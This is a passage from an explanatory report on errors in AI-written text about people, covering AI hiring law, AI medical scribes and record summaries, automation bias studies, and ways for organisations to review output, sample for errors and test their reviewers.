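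Whether the Act covers Eightfold may depend largely on where the data came from. Eightfold resembles ordinary office software if it only helps employers sort the CVs they receive, but looks more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere and sells an assessment of the person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said in 2024 that the Act could cover such dossiers and scores, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question instead of courts stretching a decades-old law.

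The case was in federal court in California by April 2026, and Mills (2026) still described the question as open in October, in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 10,000 applicants with one violation each could claim between $1 million and $10 million. A win for the plaintiffs would also let applicants see reports they currently don't know exist, which may matter more for accuracy.

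### California and the European Union

California finished two sets of rules on automated decisions in 2025. The first set took effect on October 1, 2025. It applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. Vendors may count as the employer's agents, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*. These rules target discrimination, but the records could also help someone show that a system misread a CV.

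The second set of rules comes from the state's privacy agency. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses will have to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, including hiring and dismissal. People will also be able to ask how the technology was used and, with exceptions, opt out. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover a manager who properly reviews a model's output.

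In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which covers discipline and dismissal. In October 2025, he had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements". According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting, the new law bars employers from basing discipline or dismissal decisions on AI alone. If they rely primarily on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must also get a written notice that describes the data used and names someone who can explain the decision. Unless the law sets its own date, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws passed in 2026.

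The requirement to corroborate is useful only if the other information is independent. If a manager used a chatbot to write the evaluation, and the dismissal software then read that evaluation, both could contain the same invented incident. The reviewer would need the original notes or a witness.

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for recruiting, evaluating and dismissing workers as high-risk. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Employers must tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. Systems for narrow tasks, such as sorting files into categories, can be exempt unless they profile people. It is less clear whether a general chatbot is high-risk when a manager pastes notes into it, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. An employer that gives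 such a chatbot a high-risk purpose may take on the developer's duties too.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed. The Act's current consolidated text gives the date in force. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

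## Errors in medical records and diagnosis

People use a medical record for much longer than a CV or a performance review, and many who rely on it have never met the patient. Language models now write parts of these records. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign. About 40% of GPs in the UK say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

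This invented example shows where a false fact can enter a patient's records. Ruth Calder, aged 58, phones her GP about a cough and mentions that her brother has asthma. Scribe software drafts the note, and the GP signs it. A year later she goes to hospital with breathlessness, and a doctor there uses other software to summarise her records and suggest a diagnosis.

| Stage | Possible error | What would expose it |
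|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "My brother has asthma" becomes "I have asthma" | The recording |
| Note | The transcript is right, but the note lists asthma as Calder's own | The transcript |
| Summary of earlier records | "Possible asthma" becomes "known asthma" | The original note |
| Suggested diagnosis | Asthma, although her symptoms fit heart failure better | Her symptoms and test results |
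| Literature cited for it | A study of children | The study itself |

An error at any of the first three stages creates a false claim about the patient, which can mislead even if the later stages work perfectly. If the record wrongly lists asthma, a doctor may withhold beta-blockers from a woman who could safely take them, because these heart drugs can be dangerous for people with asthma.

### Transcription

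*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of invented speech in transcripts, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, the researchers tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on about 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence or included a made-up health condition.

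Whisper's output contained more fabricated text when a recording had long silences. Medical consultations also have long silences, for instance while a doctor examines the patient. But the recordings in the study were not consultations, and speech recognition has changed since 2023, so the 1% rate is not an estimate for current medical scribes.

More recent complaints tend to be about misheard words. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, began studying AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. Patients' reports show that such errors reach medical records, but not how often this happens.

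AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's errors into the medical record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits and found that they carried 11 and 12 of the interpreter's 20 errors into the note. Of the 10 errors made in translating the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A doctor who checked the note against only the English half of the transcript would miss these errors because the two would agree.

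### The note

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for its health services. The province's purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Nine of the approved scribes invented information, such as "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

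Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and no doctor had corrected the draft notes. The vendors also produced the notes without supervision, so they could have submitted their best attempt.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on AI-drafted notes from real consultations. During a two-month pilot with 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, participants assessed 356 of their own notes. They found omissions in 18%, invented details in 11.5%, and misused facts in 9.3%, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. About two thirds of the notes had no problems.

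The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Some errors were trivial, such as a mention of substance abuse advice that the doctor had not given. But 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk, including one that falsely stated that the patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers who judged the notes partly from memory, so they may have missed some errors.

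Omissions were more common than inventions but less likely to be serious. In the Davis pilot, 7 of the 64 notes with omissions (11%) had a serious one, compared with 9 of the 41 notes with inventions (22%). Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found the same pattern in experimental notes. Doctors found inventions in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and classed 44% of these inventions as major. They found that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences, and classed 17% of these omissions as major. Major omissions still outnumbered major inventions, 286 to 84, because there were so many more omissions overall. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe.

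A system with a low error rate can still make a dangerous mistake. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also used video, in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and one of those errors was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

### What three commercial scribes got wrong

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. They gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, which included British recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, American consultations, and scripts written for the study. The scribes produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, then two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors that the models reviewed,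 618 remained.

Errors, including invented identities and dates, affected 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates in many clinics. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. One doctor confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and another confirmed all 12 in a separate sample.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed half the dose of paracetamol the doctor had specified.

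Two scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. They presented patients' descriptions as the doctor's own observations. In another case, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given. A search of the transcript for "thumb" would seem to support the scribes' record.

These rates depend heavily on how strictly a reviewer judges errors. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and gave the stricter of their two main models a more lenient instruction, asking it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, and neither figure is the true rate. If two vendors publish different error rates, the difference may come mostly from the instructions they gave their reviewers.

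| Evaluation | What it counted | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimenta | Sentences in experimental notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Taylor | Notes from real consultations | 18% | 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | Errors that survived strict review | 23% of errors | 29% of errors |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Scribes, two recordings each | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

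In other audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, far above the 23% that Fox and colleagues found. But Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

### The summary of earlier records

A summary of a patient's records draws on many notes, which may be out of date or contradict each other. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare model-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. Counting omissions, the model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the doctors' 1.82. The reviewers rated the two about equally good overall, and most of the errors had little potential for harm.

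Since August 2025, Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used an AI tool that helps write discharge summaries, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence that the tool is safe before the national rollout.

### A London patient's false diabetes

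In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening in London. He briefly worried that he had undiagnosed diabetes, then decided the letter was probably an administrative mistake. Nolan (2025) saw the man's records and reports the case, without naming him, in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

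The next day, he had a routine blood test that he had already booked. The nurse asked about his diabetes, and when he said he did not have it, they looked through his history together. He later requested his full records and found that the diagnosis came from a summary "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from Anima Health, summarises incoming documents for GP practices and suggests codes for them.

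The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but didn't mention it. Instead, it described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the previous year. It also listed medicines with doses, and gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, told Nolan on the practice's behalf that the incident was "a one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, whose job is to check and file such documents, had noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it.

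Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions and has not publicly explained how its software produced the text. The address makes it unlikely that Annie mixed in another patient's letter, because a real letter would have come from a real hospital. The text looks more like a sample document, which the model may have invented or received by mistake.

The practice explained how the error got through review, but not where it came from. An NHS employee told Nolan that such human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The case also shows a weakness in using review as the main protection, because the reviewer noticed the error and one wrong click still put it in the record.

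### How a false entry becomes history

GP records in England store important diagnoses as codes as well as text. Other systems can read the codes without opening the document behind them, and the eye screening programme uses them to find people with diabetes. Nolan presumes that this patient's screening invitation resulted from the false summary. The same entry could also have reached a referral letter or an insurance report.

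Copying makes the original source harder to find. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. If Calder's asthma appears in her GP's note, a referral letter and a discharge summary, a later reader may think that three doctors agree, when all three entries go back to the same phone call. A summary can also leave out the date and the uncertainty, so that "possible asthma" in one note becomes an established condition in the next.

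A model that accurately summarises a medical record containing an error will repeat the error. Comparing the summary with the record won't reveal it, because both contain it, so the reader has to find the original diagnosis and the test that supported it. For type 2 diabetes, this is normally a blood test.

### Suggested diagnoses and the literature cited for them

Trials show that language models can help doctors with diagnosis, but the results vary. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 American doctors and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it seem to have made little use of its better answers.

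In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues first gave doctors 20 hours of training in using language models. The doctors who then worked with GPT-4o scored 71% on written cases, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. The training may explain why this group benefited more than Goh's, but so could the newer model and the control group's lower score.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes as they worked and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The number of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups.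 OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

The trials with written cases test reasoning from correct facts, so they cannot show what happens when a record contains a false diagnosis. If Calder's record wrongly lists asthma, a model could reason well and still suggest an asthma attack. It might also flag that she has never had an inhaler, but none of these trials measured how often models flag possible errors in the facts they are given.

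The Kenyan study gives some reason to think that models can also improve the facts clinicians collect. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, probably because it prompted them to ask for missing details. But such prompts will not necessarily catch false details already recorded.

A diagnostic tool may also cite research. Jeong's test on biomedical questions showed that a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Fabricated references have also reached medical journals. The doctor should open the paper and check that it covers patients of a similar age with the same condition, because even a genuine, current guideline on asthma can be irrelevant to Calder.

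### How accurate are notes written by people?

Medical notes written by people contain many errors too. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read their notes. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. In England, one in four adults has noticed an error in their NHS record, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. That survey covered errors from any cause.

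Direct comparisons have mostly favoured people. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes blind, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay reports that the gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

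The conditions were demanding for software. According to NEJM Clinician, two recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians, though, were probably more careful than a doctor with patients waiting. The scoring method is also unreliable in some settings. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores were almost uncorrelated.

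A scribe vendor, in a comparison also cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. In a doctor's note, a hallucination might be an examination that a tired doctor recorded but never performed. On this evidence, AI scribes make more errors than careful people do. Nobody has shown how a signed AI note compares with one the same doctor would have typed at the end of a long day.

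### Checks that suit a consultation

A doctor can check a language model's note against their own memory of the conversation with the patient, and possibly against a recording, whereas a recruiter checking a statement about a candidate has to search for records. Memory fades quickly, so the best time for the doctor to check is before the next patient comes in.

Few doctors have time to listen to a whole consultation again, so when they compare the note with the recording, it makes sense to start with the details most likely to cause harm if wrong: allergies, medicines and doses, new diagnoses, and whether each condition belongs to the patient or a relative. The doctor should also confirm that every examination in the note took place and that planned tests are not listed as completed. A search for "asthma" in Calder's transcript would lead to the sentence about her brother. For a drug name,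 the audio is better evidence than the transcript, which may contain the same mishearing as the note. These checks are possible only if the clinic keeps the recording until the doctor has signed the note.

Some software can show which passage of the transcript each sentence in a note is based on. An invented aspirin allergy would then have no passage to support it. The doctor still has to read a few lines past the linked passage, because the thumb splint would seem correct from that passage alone. In a summary of earlier records, each diagnosis should link to the first entry that recorded it. In the London case, such a link would have led to a summary by Annie rather than a blood test.

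Links from a note to the transcript cannot show what the note leaves out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can delete a false sentence after seeing it, but has to remember a missing fact to notice that it is missing. The remedy is to pick out the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

Software can help more with checking the statements in a hospital summary than with finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. At that rate, it would disagree with them on two or three statements in a 40-statement summary. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), examines how such checkers overlook omissions.

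Showing patients their notes can catch some errors. If Calder saw hers, she would know at once that the asthma entry was wrong. Her GP could read the main points back to her before ending the call, or ask her to look at the note online. Patients are good at finding errors in their own history, medicines and family relationships. They are less able to judge an examination finding or a suggested diagnosis, and some will not read the note or feel able to question it. The London patient discovered the false diabetes diagnosis in his record only because he received a letter and a nurse asked him about it.

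In the Davis pilot, doctors made no changes to 143 of 960 notes (14.9%). This lack of edits is hard to interpret. Doctors may have signed some of the notes without reading them, but about two thirds of the assessed drafts needed no correction.

### What health regulators require

In the UK, the rules for a product depend largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. According to *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a doctor to review is not a medical device. Nor is software that drafts a letter from the patient's record or suggests codes for conditions that someone explicitly mentioned.

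An AI scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or if it saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review. Marketing alone can determine whether a scribe is a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes work identically, but only the one advertised as guiding diagnosis is a medical device.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products may therefore face different rules. It also argues that a summary that informs a diagnosis is in effect supporting a decision. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce known risks such as hallucination through design before relying on warnings. But for products outside device law, much of the responsibility falls on the organisations and doctors that use them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' concern that doctors are not trained to judge how accurate such products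 are.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies whether or not a scribe is a medical device. It tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and keep a hazard log. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. After introducing a scribe, the organisation should keep auditing notes and examining incident reports, using data it collects independently of the manufacturer. NHS England also keeps a register of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

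Doctors remain responsible for the notes they sign. Medical Protection (2026), which defends doctors in legal cases, advises them to make sure AI-written notes reflect the consultation accurately and omit nothing that could be relevant. Ontario's guidelines also tell doctors to review notes, but the approved AI scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. The province's auditor recommended adding this step. A confirmation button would record who approved a note, though a doctor could click it without reading the note.

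In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from medical device law. Tools that recommend diagnoses or treatments must meet several conditions to be excluded, including that a clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. That review should help a doctor find faulty reasoning, but to find a false fact, the doctor also needs to see which entry in the record the software used.

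England's health safety investigator is examining the risks of AI scribes and who is accountable for them, and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

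## How to set up review that catches errors

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on a person reading the model's output, such as a doctor who signs the scribe's note or a recruiter who compares the summary with the CV. Canada's immigration department told Kémy Adé that an officer had verified the generated content in her case, but her refusal listed work she had never done.

Review can fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers measure this bias by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how often people follow the incorrect advice.

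### Experiments with doctors, recruiters and law students

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

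The doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did.

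The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, though clearly not enough.

Automation bias also affects specialists and is older than chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

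The experiments on hiring mostly concern biased recommendations, not false statements. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of two prediction programs, neither of which was a language model. One program ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

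Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a similar experiment with 528 people and simulated language models. HR Dive reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. Their choices matched the bias of a moderately biased AI, and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations of a severely biased one.

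There is much less evidence on lawyers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, includes a survey of 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but students who check more also find more fabrications.

### What helped and what did not

Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that relying on the biased program could lead them to discriminate, but the warning made little difference, and participants still followed that program as often as the fair one. This was not simply carelessness, because participants were paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the biased program predicted performance better.

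Explanations do not reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Reviewers who form their own judgement before seeing a model's answer get limited protection from the model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions before they saw a model's answer and its sources. They then rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

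In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to them to support the model, but in only 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. The source was not necessarily what changed their minds, because a doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the source generously. No group saw the model's answer before giving their own, so the study cannot show how much answering first helped.

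Better evidence supports showing reviewers where the model might be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and traffic light were based on the averaged verdicts of three models from different families.

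The doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The method may also work less well outside the trial, because other models can often spot an error that a researcher planted but may share an error that a model makes by itself.

Better AI can make reviewers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI, an effect called "falling asleep at the wheel". In most of the medical experiments, 30% to 50% of the recommendations were wrong, but a reviewer whose software is wrong 1% of the time sees long runs of correct output, much like the ten mammograms Dratsch and colleagues used to build trust.

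### Listing the uses and forbidding some

An organisation can only review the uses of language models it knows about, so the first step is to list them. The list should include unofficial uses, such as the free chatbot in the Autofit case, which would not have appeared on a list of purchased software.

The next step is to sort the uses by what an error could do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, offers a simple method. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but treats the most severe harms as very high risk even when they are unlikely. For an employer or public body, the result might look like this:

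| Use | What an error could do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a job advert | Cause embarrassment | The writer reads it |
| Summarising a meeting | Misreport who agreed to what | Somebody who attended reads it |
| Completing references in a public report | Mislead readers | A second person opens every source |
| Summarising CVs or drafting reviews | Cost someone a job or a raise | A named checker compares each statement with the file |
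| Summarising a visa or benefit application | Cost someone their home or income | The same, and the applicant sees the facts first |
| Asking a chatbot what a candidate has done wrong | Attach an invented offence to a real person | Forbidden |

A use belongs on the forbidden list if an error could do serious harm and the checker has no independent record to compare with the output. This rules out scoring people without giving reasons. It also makes sense to forbid software from saving text directly to a personnel or medical file. The EDPS tells institutions to find another solution if they cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, and to consider whether other kinds of software could do the job. For instance, a reference manager can format citations without a language model.

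### Sources, checkers and records

Every claim that could count against a person needs a source before the draft reaches whoever makes the decision. The person who wants to use the claim should supply the document and the passage, because a busy checker who has to search for evidence will be tempted to let the claim stand. If that person can't supply them, the draft should omit the claim.

Making the source easy to open should help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. But Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Checkers might avoid this by reading the source passage and writing down what it establishes before they read the model's sentence. None of these experiments tested that, so an organisation that tries it should measure whether it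 works.

The checker should be a named person who did not write the prompt, and they need enough time. Thirty summaries with ten statements each contain 300 statements, which take five hours to check at one minute each. A manager who sets aside one hour allows 12 seconds per statement.

Checkers also need the authority to reject a draft without asking permission, even if this delays the decision. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Written grounds for rejection would help, such as "no source", "wrong person" or "source says less than the draft".

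Software can do only some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. The checkers had the most trouble detecting misrepresented content.

For each document, the organisation should keep:

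- the prompt and any files that went with it
- the name and version of the model
- the original output
- dated copies of the sources, since web pages change
- the corrections, with the checker's name

Such records could have helped settle the Autofit and Adé cases. They also contain personal data, so the organisation needs a date for deleting them.

### Letting the person reply

If the Canadian department had sent Adé the false list of duties before it decided, one email could have prevented the refusal.

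The affected person needs to see the facts the decision will be based on, with their sources, and to know how to reply and by when. Someone with the authority to change the decision has to read the reply. If the person doesn't reply, that doesn't confirm the facts, because the message may have gone to an old address.

An employer with hundreds of applicants could show each one the summary of their CV before anyone else reads it. This would also help applicants whom the employer never interviews. A fraud investigation may require an exception, because a warning could lead someone to destroy evidence. In that case, a second, independent checker is a reasonable substitute.

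### What a clean sample proves

The organisation also needs to know how many errors still get through. Suppose it produces 10,000 statements about people in a year. It picks 300 at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If 1% of all the statements were false, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99^300 = 0.049

That is about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. But the year's output of 10,000 could still contain up to about 100 false statements.

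A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of statements checked:

| Statements checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the sample of 300 contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. With three errors, it is about 2.6%.

The shortcut works only if the statements are independent. Suppose that 2% of profiles describe a namesake and are wrong throughout, and that the 300 statements come from just 15 profiles of 20 statements each. The chance that all 15 profiles are about the right person is

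0.98^15 = 0.74

The sample would probably contain no false statements, even though 2% of all statements are false. Taking one statement from each of 300 profiles reduces the chance of finding none to about 0.2%.

An overall sample with no errors is also weak evidence about small groups. If only 30 of the 300 statements concern people whose records are in another language, the upper limit on their error rate is about 10%. Groups more likely to suffer errors need their own samples.

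### Testing the reviewers

The sampling calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. To test this, a colleague can insert known errors into some drafts without telling the reviewers which drafts, then count how many errors they catch.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) in three months and also find 70 genuine errors. The drafts probably contained about 100 genuine errors (70 / 0.70), of which the reviewers missed about 30. With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so they could have missed between about 15 and 55 genuine errors.

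The sampling estimate also has to account for missed errors. If the people who check the random sample also catch only 70% of errors and find none in 300 statements, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.4% instead of 1%, or about 140 false statements in 10,000.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors are as hard to find as real ones. The best source of examples is the organisation's own record of past errors, including those someone caught in time. The planted errors should include a namesake's conviction attributed to the wrong person, an old job given as current and a real source that does not support the claim, as well as obvious inventions.

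Some of the test statements should be unfavorable but true, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that tests take place. It is better for managers to use the results to adjust workloads and instructions than to punish individuals, because punishment may lead reviewers to reject anything doubtful. Someone must remove every planted error before a draft leaves the office. In a hospital, the test should use copies of records instead of live ones.

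The organisation should repeat both tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since a newer model can give more wrong answers than the old one. It also needs to decide in advance what test results would lead it to stop using the model, and who has the authority to stop it.

### What checking costs

A model saves time only if drafting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose that a summary takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With a model, it takes 5 minutes to draft and 12 to check, and one draft in five needs 15 minutes of correction. The saving per summary is

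30 − (5 + 12 + 0.2 × 15) = 10 minutes

If the time for checking and corrections were not counted, the model would appear to save 25 minutes per summary. If checking took 25 minutes because the sources were hard to find, using the model would add 3 minutes per summary.

Reviewers may edit a draft less even when it contains more errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial of AI-generated summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited less of the AI summaries than of those written by doctors, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. An organisation that measured only how much doctors edited would have counted this as a success.

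Checking can be lighter for low-risk uses, which is the main reason to sort uses by risk first. A high-risk use that saves time only when nobody checks it properly belongs on the forbidden list.

### What to ask a supplier

The EDPS recommends assessing an AI system's risks before committing any money, and putting the information that suppliers must provide into the call for tenders. Its guidance is for EU institutions and covers every kind of AI system, but other organisations can adapt it. The right-hand column shows how its requests could apply to software that writes about people:

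| What the EDPS recommends requesting | A question to ask |
|---|---|
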